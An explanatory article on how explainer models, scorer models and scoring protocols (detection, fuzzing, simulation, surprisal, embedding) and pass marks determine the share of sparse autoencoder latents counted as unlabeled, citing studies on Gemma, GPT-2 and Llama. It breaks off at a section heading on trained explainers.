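# How explainer models and scoring protocols change the share of latents left unlabeled

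## How a latent gets a label and when it counts as unlabeled

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that people can name. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations. Most single units in a layer, called neurons, respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to describe. An SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, in the hope that each direction stands for one thing. These learned directions are the latents. Many papers call them features, but *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the concepts that the model is presumed to represent.

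Latents don't come with names, so researchers ask a language model, the explainer, to write a short label for each one. A scorer, which can be the same model or a second one, then uses the label to predict where the latent fires. Latents whose labels lead to poor predictions make up the unlabeled share. This share may reflect how much of the network humans cannot name, as readers often assume, but it may depend more on the explainer, the scorer or the person who set the test.

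### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

The encoder of an SAE computes one number per latent from the activation vector x, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. A latent fires on a token when its entry in f is above zero, and its column in W_dec is the direction it adds to the sum. Training penalizes both the distance between x and x̂ and, through a sparsity penalty, activity among the latents. Because there are far more latents than numbers in x, an SAE trained without the sparsity penalty could copy x without finding any structure in it.

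The function σ helps keep most latents at zero. It can set to zero only negative values (ReLU), all but the K largest values (TopK), or all values below a threshold that the SAE learns for each latent (JumpReLU, the main choice in Gemma Scope 2). ReLU alone leaves many small positive values, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, so ReLU SAEs need an extra penalty.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE that turns 3,584 numbers from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, into 16,384 latents. This SAE is small; the largest in Gemma Scope 2 have a million latents for a single layer. Typically, fewer than 1 percent of an SAE's latents fire on a given input.

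Labeling many thousands of latents by hand is impractical. The three experts who tried out DECODE, a tool for diagnosing bad labels, needed between half a minute and a little over a minute per judgment, even with ready-made labels. At one minute each, 16,384 latents would take 273 hours, and a million would take more than eight working years. Automated labeling is cheap by comparison. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes an open labeling pipeline, estimated in July 2024 that labeling 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

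### One latent through the pipeline

OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced the explain-then-score procedure. GPT-4 wrote labels for GPT-2's neurons, then predicted the neurons' activations from those labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) scaled the procedure to millions of SAE latents. It illustrates the procedure with a latent that fires on words for returning and turning back.

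The work begins with a corpus. Paulo and colleagues ran the model under study over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded the activation of every latent on every token. For the return latent the record is almost entirely zeros. It is silent on "frozen pizzas, snacks" and on "kindergarten, first, second", and it fires in "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "will return to about its". (A latent that never fires in the corpus leaves nothing to label, which was the case for 15 percent of the latents in one large SAE.)

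The experimenter shows the explainer exemplars chosen from the excerpts on which the latent fires. Paulo and colleagues used 40 per latent, each 32 tokens long, with the firing token anywhere in the excerpt. An experimenter can take the excerpts with the strongest activations or sample across the whole range, and the choice can produce quite different labels.

The explainer (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in the main setup) receives the exemplars with the firing tokens in double angle brackets and the activation strengths listed after each exemplar. The prompt calls for a short description of what the marked text has in common and forbids lists of possible interpretations. For the return latent, the explainer wrote "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and added that these often signal a return, a reversal or some other shift.

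The same prompt requires a label in the last line of the answer, whatever the exemplars look like. So an "unlabeled" latent in a study of this kind does have a label, but one that scored poorly.

To measure how well the label fits, the experimenter collects excerpts that the explainer has not seen. Paulo and colleagues drew 100 on which the latent fires, ten from each decile of its activations, and 100 on which it does not. The excerpts must be new because a label that described only the 40 exemplars would score perfectly on them. Without the non-firing excerpts, "any text at all" would score perfectly for every latent.

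In detection, the simplest of the tests, the scorer receives the label and five shuffled excerpts at a time, and marks each excerpt 1 if it fits the label or 0 if it doesn't. In the illustration, it gives a 1 to the excerpts containing "We needed to go back", "The term 'regression' was" and "game species were driven", and a 0 to those containing "baritone Christopher Dylan" and "except for students entering". It accepts "regression", a noun, even though the label specifies prepositions and verbs. The scorer is matching the idea of return and ignoring the grammar, so a label can be somewhat wrong and still earn points.

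Suppose that over the full 200 excerpts, the scorer gave a 1 to 85 of the 100 firing excerpts and a 0 to 95 of the 100 others. Averaging the two accuracies, one of several ways to compute a score, gives 0.90.

The share of latents counted as unlabeled also depends on the pass mark, even when the SAE, the labels and the scorer's answers stay the same. On an SAE with 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74, with the middle half of the sample between 0.63 and 0.85. Random labels had a median of 0.51. A pass mark of 0.63 would leave about a quarter of the sampled latents unlabeled, a mark of 0.74 would leave half, and a mark of 0.85 would leave three quarters.

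### The unlabeled share

The quantity in question is a fraction:

unlabeled share = (latents whose score is below the pass mark) / (latents scored)

The experimenter chooses every term in this fraction. The denominator is seldom every latent in the SAE. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, evaluates up to 1,000 latents per SAE and filters out those that fire too rarely. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page in a public catalogue of latents, lists similar settings for its own run and a 30-token limit on labels. The score in the numerator depends on the corpus, the exemplars, the explainer, the scorer and the kind of test. With several explainers, the experimenter must also decide whether to give a latent the score of its best label or the average across labels. In the DECODE study, each latent had three labels with three scores each, so nine scores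 had to be reduced to one verdict.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies latents from a model that predicts protein structure. It sampled 150 latents from one band of firing rates, and 141 passed a screen. Its test uses no labels. A judge sees four excerpts on which the latent fires and one on which it does not, and has to pick out the one on which it does not. Guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. The paper counts a latent as interpretable if the judge succeeds at least 50 percent of the time. The released code also stores a weaker criterion, performance better than chance at p < 0.05, which 61 of the 141 latents meet and 80 (57 percent) fail. At least as many fail the paper's 50 percent threshold, since any latent that meets it also meets the weaker criterion.

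Other studies have no pass mark and instead let a judge decline to label a latent. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models looked at the excerpts for each latent and either proposed a concept of one to three words or answered "no clear concept". The unlabeled share was 0, 4 or 16 percent, depending on the type of SAE. With 25 latents of each type, the gap between 0 and 4 percent is a single latent. Nobody tested the proposed concepts on new text, so these percentages measure whether a judge had a concept to propose, which is a much easier standard than predicting where the latent fires.

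### What a failed latent may mean

A low score records that a scorer could not predict a latent from its label. There are at least five ways to get there.

The latent may fire on a jumble of text with no coherent pattern, so that no label could fit it well. Kim and colleagues call this noisy activation, and their three experts, working separately, put between 43 and 47 percent of the 16,384 latents in that class. Patterns that the explainers had missed accounted for only 5 to 9 percent. These figures suggest that missing labels are due more to the latents than to the explainers, but the evidence is limited. Each expert reached a final verdict by hand on only about a hundred latents, and a classifier trained on the experts' judgments classified the rest. Its assignments agreed poorly with a reference set that the researchers built afterwards.

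A latent can also go unlabeled because the explainer missed a pattern that is there. One latent of Gemma 2 9B fires on descriptions of food and meals. Given randomly sampled exemplars, the explainer labeled it as firing on tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity. That label scored 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing. Given the exemplars with the strongest activations, the explainer produced a label about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89. With any pass mark between those scores, the latent counts as unlabeled in the first run and labeled in the second. Paulo and colleagues also expect their pipeline to do poorly on latents that depend on more text than fits in the 32-token excerpts the explainer receives.

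Some patterns do not fit a short phrase. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. An accurate label for this latent still fits in a line, but one for a latent with six such conditions would not, especially under a limit of 30 tokens. OpenAI raised this problem for neurons at the outset, and also suggested that a unit might represent a single concept for which humans have no word. Of the possible reasons a latent goes unlabeled, this last one is closest to what people usually have in mind when they quote the unlabeled share. It is also the hardest to confirm, because a latent that represents such a concept is hard to distinguish from one that represents no concept.

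Other latents can be understood from their effect on the model's output but not from the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that causes Gemma 2 9B to output words associated with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6. EleutherAI describes a similar latent in Pythia, a family of small research models. It activates on all kinds of function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer could not label it until it was also shown the tokens the latent promotes, which were "her", "she", "herself" and their variants. Even with the right label, a scorer that sees only input text has to work out where Pythia is about to produce a gendered pronoun.

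This reading weakens the first one, because a judge who looks only at the text that activates the pronoun latent would call it noise. Kim and colleagues concede that latents of this kind may need a separate category from noisy activation. Their experts had no such category to choose, so an unknown part of the 43 to 47 percent may be latents of this kind.

Finally, a label may score low because the scorer made a mistake. Paulo and colleagues labeled one latent as verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate movement. When the scorer had to predict activations token by token, it chose "waited" in one passage and missed "to close down", where the latent does fire. The label scored 0.04 on this test, but 0.74 with a method that compared its meaning with that of whole excerpts. EleutherAI had similar trouble with fuzzing, a test in which a scorer judges whether marked tokens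 fit the label. Its scorer did very badly at spotting wrongly marked excerpts, and the group suspected that the task was too hard for the model.

### Bad labels that pass

Scorers also pass labels that they should fail, so the unlabeled share is not an upper bound on the share of latents that cannot be named. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons of GPT-2 XL. They found high error rates even among the most confident labels, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the labels implied.

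Kim and colleagues tried a rule that sorts latents by their scores alone. It passed as well explained 58 percent of the latents marked noisy in their reference set. The rule required an average score of only 0.35, which is lenient because guessing scores 0.5. One author, assisted by a language model, judged the 233 latents in the reference set. A stricter threshold would presumably have passed fewer noisy latents but also rejected more good labels.

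Test items can also be flawed in a way that allows a high score without a good label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) took fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 latents and applied a rule that answers yes if the middle token of the excerpt is marked, without using the label. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and the few items that could show whether the models relied on this shortcut gave no sign that they did.

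Some latents also have accurate labels that pass scoring, even though the latents themselves divide inputs in odd ways. One of DECODE's experts compared a latent that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", with a neighbor that fires on "state". The first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Both labels were faithful, and no test that looks at one latent at a time would have caught the arbitrary boundary between the two latents.

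## What the label scores measure

Detection is one of five text-based scores that Paulo and colleagues compared, along with simulation, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding. The scorer does a different task in each test, so an error in a label can lower its score on one test without affecting its score on another. Intervention scoring, which measures how the model's output changes when someone turns the latent up, is separate from these five.

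### Simulation

In simulation, the test from OpenAI's original procedure, the scorer predicts an activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p:

r = Σ (a_i − ā)(p_i − p̄) / √( Σ (a_i − ā)² × Σ (p_i − p̄)² )

The sums run over every token i in all the test excerpts, and ā and p̄ are the average activation and average prediction. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0. Doubling all the predictions, or adding the same amount to each, leaves r unchanged, so the scorer doesn't have to get the scale right.

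Mistakes about where a latent activates can sharply lower a label's simulation score. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent labeled "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". The label scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognize a URL but had to guess which parts of it activated the latent.

Scores depend less on how strongly a latent activates than on which tokens activate it. A latent's activation is zero on almost all tokens, so simulating it mostly means finding the few exceptions. Scorers also judge strength poorly. When EleutherAI told Llama 3.1 8B which latents were active and had it rate their strength from 0 to 9, the ratings correlated with the true activations at only 0.16 to 0.21.

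Simulation takes a lot of compute, so experimenters usually run it on a small test set that mixes the excerpts with the strongest activations and some random text. This "top-and-random" mix affects what a high score means. OpenAI described a score of 0.8 as meaning that the label accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behavior. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the work, reports an average score of 0.147 for neurons in the layer OpenAI used for one comparison.

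The mix of strongly firing and random excerpts can also give high scores to labels that are too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the overly broad label "stop" still got a high simulation score for a "don't stop" unit. The strongly firing excerpts all contain "stop", and a few random excerpts are unlikely to contain it in other contexts. EleutherAI calls simulation "biased toward recall" because it checks that the label covers the cases where the unit fires but barely checks that it excludes the rest.

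### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues grade detection, the test on whole excerpts, by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of firing excerpts accepted + share of non-firing excerpts rejected)

A label's sensitivity is the share of activating excerpts that the scorer correctly identifies from the label, and its specificity is the share of non-activating excerpts that the scorer correctly rejects. A label can name the wrong token without lowering either score if the scorer can still use it to pick out the right excerpts.

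Other studies score the same kind of answer differently. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, according to the formula in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). Plain and balanced accuracy are the same when there are equal numbers of firing and non-firing excerpts, but they can differ widely otherwise. The older fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia that Chen examined have twenty firing excerpts and five non-firing ones per latent. A scorer that output "yes" for every excerpt would get 0.80 by plain accuracy and 0.50 by balanced accuracy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses AUROC, the probability that a firing excerpt ranks above a non-firing one. Its firing excerpts are the ones with the strongest activations, so missing weak activations doesn't lower a label's score.

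Fuzzing has the same yes-or-no format, but the scorer judges marked tokens. In the prompt that Paulo and colleagues wrote, an excerpt counts as correct only if every marked token fits the label. Wrong marks can be on other tokens in an excerpt where the latent fires or, as in the Neuronpedia runs, on tokens in an excerpt where it doesn't. The scorer doesn't have to find the right token because candidates are already marked, which is why the URL label did so well.

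Fuzzing scores labels too highly when they name the right tokens but leave out the context. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that its scores were unreliable under every pipeline change they tried.

### Surprisal and embedding

In surprisal scoring, the scorer answers no question. It is a base model, one trained only to continue text, and the experimenter measures how much the label helps it predict an excerpt. For an excerpt x and a label z,

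information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences")

where the quoted phrase is a dummy label. A good label should help more with firing excerpts than with the others, so the score is the AUROC of the information value.

The probability p covers every word of the excerpt, so a label that names the topic can help with many words, while a label that names one word may help only with that word. This should favor labels about subject matter, even vague ones, over exact labels about a comma or a conjunction. Paulo and colleagues think the setup could be improved.

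In embedding scoring, a small model turns the label and each excerpt into vectors, and the score is the AUROC of their cosine similarity. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and saw no significant gain from one with 7 billion. The position of the firing token does not affect the score, and a rough match in subject is often enough for a label to score well.

Some good labels get low embedding scores. One latent fires on "plus" in sentences such as "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs". Its label, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding. The label identifies the right token, but a sentence about building costs doesn't resemble a phrase about conjunctions.

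### A latent for "return" in financial text

Suppose a latent fires on "return" only in financial text, and the explainer labels it "the word return". The label identifies the right word but omits the financial context.

In fuzzing, the scorer might receive "an annual **return** of 6 percent", with "return" marked, and accept it. It rejects the same phrase with "annual" marked, and "two eggs and a cup of flour" with "eggs" marked. All three answers are correct. None of these examples tests the condition missing from the label, so the label can score 1.00 without it.

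In detection, the scorer is given whole, unmarked excerpts. It correctly accepts "an annual return of 6 percent", but it also accepts "please return the books by Friday", on which the latent does not fire. If 40 of the 100 non-firing excerpts use "return" in some ordinary sense, the scorer wrongly accepts all 40. Sensitivity is then 1.00, specificity is 0.60, and balanced accuracy is 0.80. With a pass mark of 0.85, the latent counts as labeled under fuzzing and unlabeled under detection.

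Putting the same 40 excerpts into the fuzzing test would hardly change its score, because the wrong marks fall on random tokens and few of those would be "return". The scorer would accept an excerpt with two marks only if both were on "return".

Detection reveals the mistake only if the test includes non-firing excerpts that contain "return", and a random draw rarely supplies them. If just one of the 100 non-firing excerpts contained the word, the label would score 0.995 on detection as well. Most latents are active in less than 0.1 percent of the text, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random non-firing excerpts cannot show whether a latent fires on a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They propose drawing the non-firing excerpts from text that activates latents with similar decoder directions, since those latents should fire on similar text.

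The opposite label, "reports of investment performance", gives the condition under which the latent fires but omits the word it fires on. It would do well on detection because it picks out the right excerpts. In fuzzing, the scorer might accept a mark on "percent" or "annual", since both words belong in such a report.

Paulo and colleagues found a real latent with the first kind of gap. It fires on "is" and neighboring words in sentences like "this is technically correct syntax", and its label is "Verbs that link a subject to additional information ...". The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The scorer identified the verbs when they were marked. Without the marks, it rejected many sentences on which the latent fires and accepted others that only sounded formal or descriptive.

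### Agreement with people and among the scores

To check the scores against human judgment, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels on 700 excerpts, with at least five per label. The scale ran from 1, for a label unrelated to the text, to 4, for one that describes the activation of the tokens. The Spearman correlation with the human ratings, which compares rankings, was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding.

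This evidence for fuzzing is weaker than it looks. With 81 labels, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.79, which includes the figures for simulation and detection. The top grade also depends on tokens, which favors tests that work on tokens. No grade penalizes a label for fitting text where the latent is inactive, so a rater looking at financial excerpts could give "the word return" a 4 every time.

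Paulo and colleagues also computed all five scores for 800 labels from one SAE on Gemma 2 9B. The Spearman correlations between them were:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing correlates well with simulation, since both depend on individual tokens, as does embedding with surprisal, since both depend on the whole excerpt. The two pairs correlate only weakly with each other, and detection falls between them. Simulation has the lowest average correlation with the other scores in these figures, at 0.41 against 0.47 for surprisal, although Paulo and colleagues describe surprisal as the least correlated.

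Simulation scores may disagree with fuzzing and detection scores partly because the simulator makes mistakes. On a smaller set of 100 latents, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised simulation's correlation with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75 and with detection from 0.31 to 0.38. The gap between the two correlations stayed about the same, so a better simulator doesn't make the tests interchangeable.

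### What each score costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each latent on 100 excerpts:

| Score | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens per latent | Llama 3.1 70B, per 100,000 latents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
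| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The all-at-once version takes the predictions for all tokens from the probabilities that the scorer assigns inside the prompt. Providers of leading closed models do not release those probabilities, so anyone without a local model has to use the token-by-token version, in which the scorer writes out its predictions. Embedding scoring needs about 4,000 input tokens per latent and costs around $50 per 100,000 latents.

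Scoring the labels for an SAE with a million latents costs between about $500 with embedding and $2.2 million with token-by-token simulation using Claude. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding to filter out bad labels quickly, then judging the rest with fuzzing and detection together. Running both costs less than half as much as the cheaper kind of simulation, and it can reveal when a label identifies the right token but misses the context.

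### Balanced test sets and rare latents

Tests usually contain about as many firing excerpts as non-firing ones, or more. In ordinary text almost every excerpt is non-firing, so a good test score may not mean that the label predicts firing well there.

A label with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity has a balanced accuracy of 0.875, well above the median detection score of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues report. In a test with 100 firing and 100 non-firing excerpts, the scorer accepts 80 of the firing excerpts and 5 of the others, so 94 percent of the excerpts it accepts are real firings.

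Now suppose that the latent fires in one context in a thousand. Precision, the share of accepted contexts that are real firings, depends on the firing frequency q:

precision = q × sensitivity / ( q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity) )

If a latent fires in 100 of 100,000 contexts, a scorer might accept 80 of those and 5 percent of the other 99,900, or 4,995 contexts. Only 80 of the 5,075 accepted contexts would be real firings, a precision of 1.6 percent. With the same acceptance rates, precision would be 14 percent if the latent fired in one context in a hundred, and 64 percent if it fired in one in ten. Balanced accuracy is 0.875 in all three cases.

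A test with 100 non-firing excerpts is too small to show whether accepted contexts are mostly real firings. Even if the scorer makes no errors on them, the true error rate could be up to about 3 percent. For a latent that fires in one context in a thousand, that could mean thirty false alarms for every real firing. At the same firing rate, a label with 80 percent sensitivity needs a specificity of 99.92 percent for half of the accepted contexts to be real, and measuring that takes thousands of non-firing excerpts.

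In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 metrics penalize concepts that are too broad. They took a correct concept for a unit and added random inputs until it covered twice as many. A sound metric should then give a lower score, and they counted any drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across neurons and other units from vision and language models, balanced accuracy dropped for only 54 percent of units, AUROC for 59 percent, and correlation on top-and-random samples for 60 percent. Ordinary correlation and F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, dropped for more than 99 percent.

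A unit that fires on one input in a thousand shows why the failures occur. The doubled concept adds one false positive among the 999 inputs where the unit doesn't fire. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5, F1 to 0.67 and ordinary correlation to 0.71, while balanced accuracy falls only to 0.9995. The experiments covered no SAE latents, but since the failures come from rare firing, the problem should be at least as bad for latents as for the units in the study.

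The problem with simulation scores comes more from the sampling than from the formula. On neurons whose function was known in advance, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how reliably each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation over ordinary samples scored highest, at 0.88, while correlation over top-and-random samples scored 0.66. They think the sampling also explains why the audit in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found relatively low F1 for labels with very high simulation scores.

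A label that is too narrow is easier to catch than one that is too broad. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed a random half of the concept's inputs, balanced accuracy dropped for 99 percent of units. Balanced accuracy is therefore far better for distinguishing "cats" from "black cats" than for distinguishing "cats" from "animals".

### Labels on arbitrary text

EleutherAI tried its labels outside a balanced test by using them to replace the SAE's encoder. A language model read the labels and predicted which latents were active on a piece of text. If the labels captured everything about the latents, these predictions could replace the encoder's output. In preliminary runs, the substitution almost completely destroyed the performance of the model under study.

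To find out where the predictions went wrong, EleutherAI gave Llama 3.1 8B excerpts of 32 tokens and had it judge, from the label alone, whether each latent was active on the last token. The latents came from an SAE on Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents, about 50 of which are active at a time. For each excerpt, Llama judged all the active latents and 1,000 random inactive ones.

The scorer identified 42 percent of the active latents when labels were written from exemplars across the whole range of activations, and 34 percent when they were written from only the strongest exemplars. A larger scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, identified 44 percent. In EleutherAI's earlier tests with selected excerpts, labels had a balanced accuracy of 0.76. Judging a single token is harder than judging a whole excerpt, so part of the shortfall comes from the task. Still, most of the latents active on a given token had labels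 that would not have led a reader to expect them there.

False alarms were a bigger obstacle. The scorer correctly rejected about 90 percent of inactive latents. Across the SAE's 131,000 latents, a 10 percent error rate means about 13,000 wrongly called active, compared with about 21 of the 50 active ones correctly identified. EleutherAI estimates that specificity, the share of inactive latents correctly rejected, would have to reach 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Keeping only predictions made with more than 99.9 percent confidence still left about 170 latents, and these almost never included the active ones.

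EleutherAI reports an AUROC of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.24 for the first set of labels, using only 1,000 inactive latents per excerpt. With all 131,000 latents and the same error rates, F1 would fall to about 0.003, while AUROC would not change.

When EleutherAI added each label's fuzzing score to the prompt, sensitivity rose from 42 to 58 percent, and adding detection scores helped almost as much. Labels with higher scores also led to more correct predictions. So readers can use the scores to judge which of two labels to trust more, even when neither is good enough to predict the latent in ordinary text.

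### What it means to pass

A label that passes fuzzing fits the tokens on which the latent fires better than it fits other tokens. A label that passes detection separates firing excerpts from the non-firing excerpts in the test, which may be nothing like the firing ones. To pass simulation, a label must be enough to locate the firing tokens, usually in text chosen because the latent fires strongly there. A label can pass embedding or surprisal scoring just by sharing a subject with the firing excerpts. None of these results ensures that the latent will fire when the labeled concept appears in a new text.

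The same pass mark is also stricter under some scoring methods than others. Paulo and colleagues report that labels by Llama 3.1 70B have a median score of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.29 on simulation. Random labels score about 0.5 on fuzzing and about 0 on simulation. A pass mark of 0.5 would leave fewer than a quarter of the latents unlabeled under fuzzing and more than half under simulation.

Detection and simulation can leave different latents unlabeled even when their pass marks are set to give the same unlabeled share. Suppose an experimenter sets each pass mark at the median score, so that each method leaves half of the latents unlabeled. Given the correlation of 0.44 between the two scores, and assuming that they jointly follow a normal distribution, about 35 percent of the latents would pass one test and fail the other.

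## Experiments that change the explainer or the scorer

If latents go unlabeled because the explainer is too weak to describe them, a stronger explainer should reduce the unlabeled share. Researchers have tested this by replacing the explainer while keeping the latents and the scoring the same. Others have kept the labels and replaced the scorer.

### Early results on neurons

OpenAI ran the first comparison of this kind in 2023, on the neurons of GPT-2. More capable explainers wrote labels with higher simulation scores, although Bau Lab describes the improvement as slow. Even GPT-4 wrote worse labels than human contractors. Requiring a simulation score of 0.8 would leave 99.7 percent of the neurons unlabeled.

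The low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves. OpenAI also searched one layer for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that were easy to explain. Bau Lab reports that these directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for ordinary neurons in the same layer. The search selected for high scores, which tilts the comparison toward the directions, but the result shows that the method could produce high scores when a unit suited a short label. Scores also fell steeply as the model under study got larger, so a better explainer may leave just as much unlabeled if researchers use it on a bigger model.

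### Larger explainers and people

EleutherAI repeated the comparison on SAE latents in July 2024. Language models labeled 350 latents from GPT-2, and one of the researchers labeled 35. Better models again wrote better labels, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet somewhat ahead of the open models. The human's labels were similar to the models', though 35 latents are too few to detect a small difference.

Paulo and colleagues later published figures for latents from Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the median score for each labeler, with the range they report for the middle half of the latents:

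| Labeler | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | −0.02 (−0.02–0.00) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.26 (0.23–0.30) | 0.64 (0.54–0.75) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) | 0.67 (0.57–0.80) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 (0.65–0.85) | 0.75 (0.68–0.84) | 0.30 (0.28–0.32) | 0.70 (0.58–0.81) |
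| Human | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.75 (0.66–0.85) | 0.36 (0.32–0.39) | 0.71 (0.62–0.81) |

Increasing the explainer's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the median fuzzing score by 0.06 and the median detection score by 0.04. Beyond that, the choice of explainer made little difference on these two tests. People labeled only 100 latents, and scores vary so widely that a median from 100 latents is uncertain by about ±0.03. The order of the last three labelers on fuzzing and detection is therefore not meaningful.

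People clearly led on simulation, which depends on finding the exact tokens, but it is uncertain how much weight that lead deserves. The simulation scores come from only 100 latents, and their ranges are oddly narrow given that individual labels scored 0.04 and 0.73. The ranges may be margins of error for the median, in which case the human range just touches those of Claude and Llama 70B.

These results give rough estimates of the unlabeled share. If a latent needs a detection score of at least 0.63 to count as labeled, Llama 70B leaves a quarter of the latents unlabeled. Llama 8B leaves about a third, assuming its scores are spread evenly between the lower quartile and the median. The same assumption gives about a fifth for Claude and slightly less than a quarter for the human labelers. Compared with a good open model like Llama 70B, a very weak explainer therefore adds perhaps nine percentage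 points to the share, and Claude or a person removes roughly two to five.

Claude may have been at a disadvantage, since Paulo and colleagues did not optimize their prompts for it. Asking an explainer to reason step by step before answering didn't help either. With Llama 70B, the median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76, while detection fell from 0.74 to 0.73 and embedding from 0.68 to 0.65. EleutherAI had found the same on GPT-2, where the extra reasoning led the explainer to focus on irrelevant details and produce vaguer labels.

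### The same labels with a different scorer

A low score can also come from a scorer that fails to apply a good label. To measure this, Paulo and colleagues gave the same labels to three scorers:

| Scorer | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.26 (0.25–0.31) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) |
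| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) | 0.33 (0.29–0.36) |

The smallest scorer gave lower scores on all three tests. A group that switches to a smaller scorer and keeps its old pass mark will so report more unlabeled latents, even if the latents and labels stay the same. EleutherAI found that scores from small and large scorers correlate, and suggested that a calibration curve could convert one to the other.

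In the two tables, the fuzzing and detection figures for Llama 8B as a scorer are identical to those for Llama 8B as an explainer, including both ends of each range. This may be a coincidence, or both rows may have come from the same runs, with Llama 8B in both roles. In the second case, the 0.06 drop on fuzzing would combine the effects of using a smaller explainer and a smaller scorer. The embedding scores, which come from a separate embedding model, fell from 0.67 to 0.64, which is some independent evidence that the small explainer's labels are worse.

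As scorers, Claude and Llama 70B have similar medians on detection, but Claude's scores are more spread out, so the two can leave quite different shares of latents unlabeled. Claude's lower quartile is 0.58, against 0.63 for Llama. At a pass mark of 0.63, Claude would leave roughly a third of the latents unlabeled and Llama a quarter, even though Claude is the more capable scorer. This difference is about as large as the effect of replacing Llama 70B with Llama 8B as the explainer. At a pass mark of 0.85, Claude instead passes slightly more latents than Llama.

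Changing the scorer from Llama 70B to Claude raised the median simulation score by 0.04, while changing the explainer from Llama 8B to Llama 70B raised it by only 0.03. Some of the low simulation scores in the literature must therefore be due to the simulator. Bau Lab notes that OpenAI's simulators also improved with size but were still worse than people at the task.

### Explainers trained for the task

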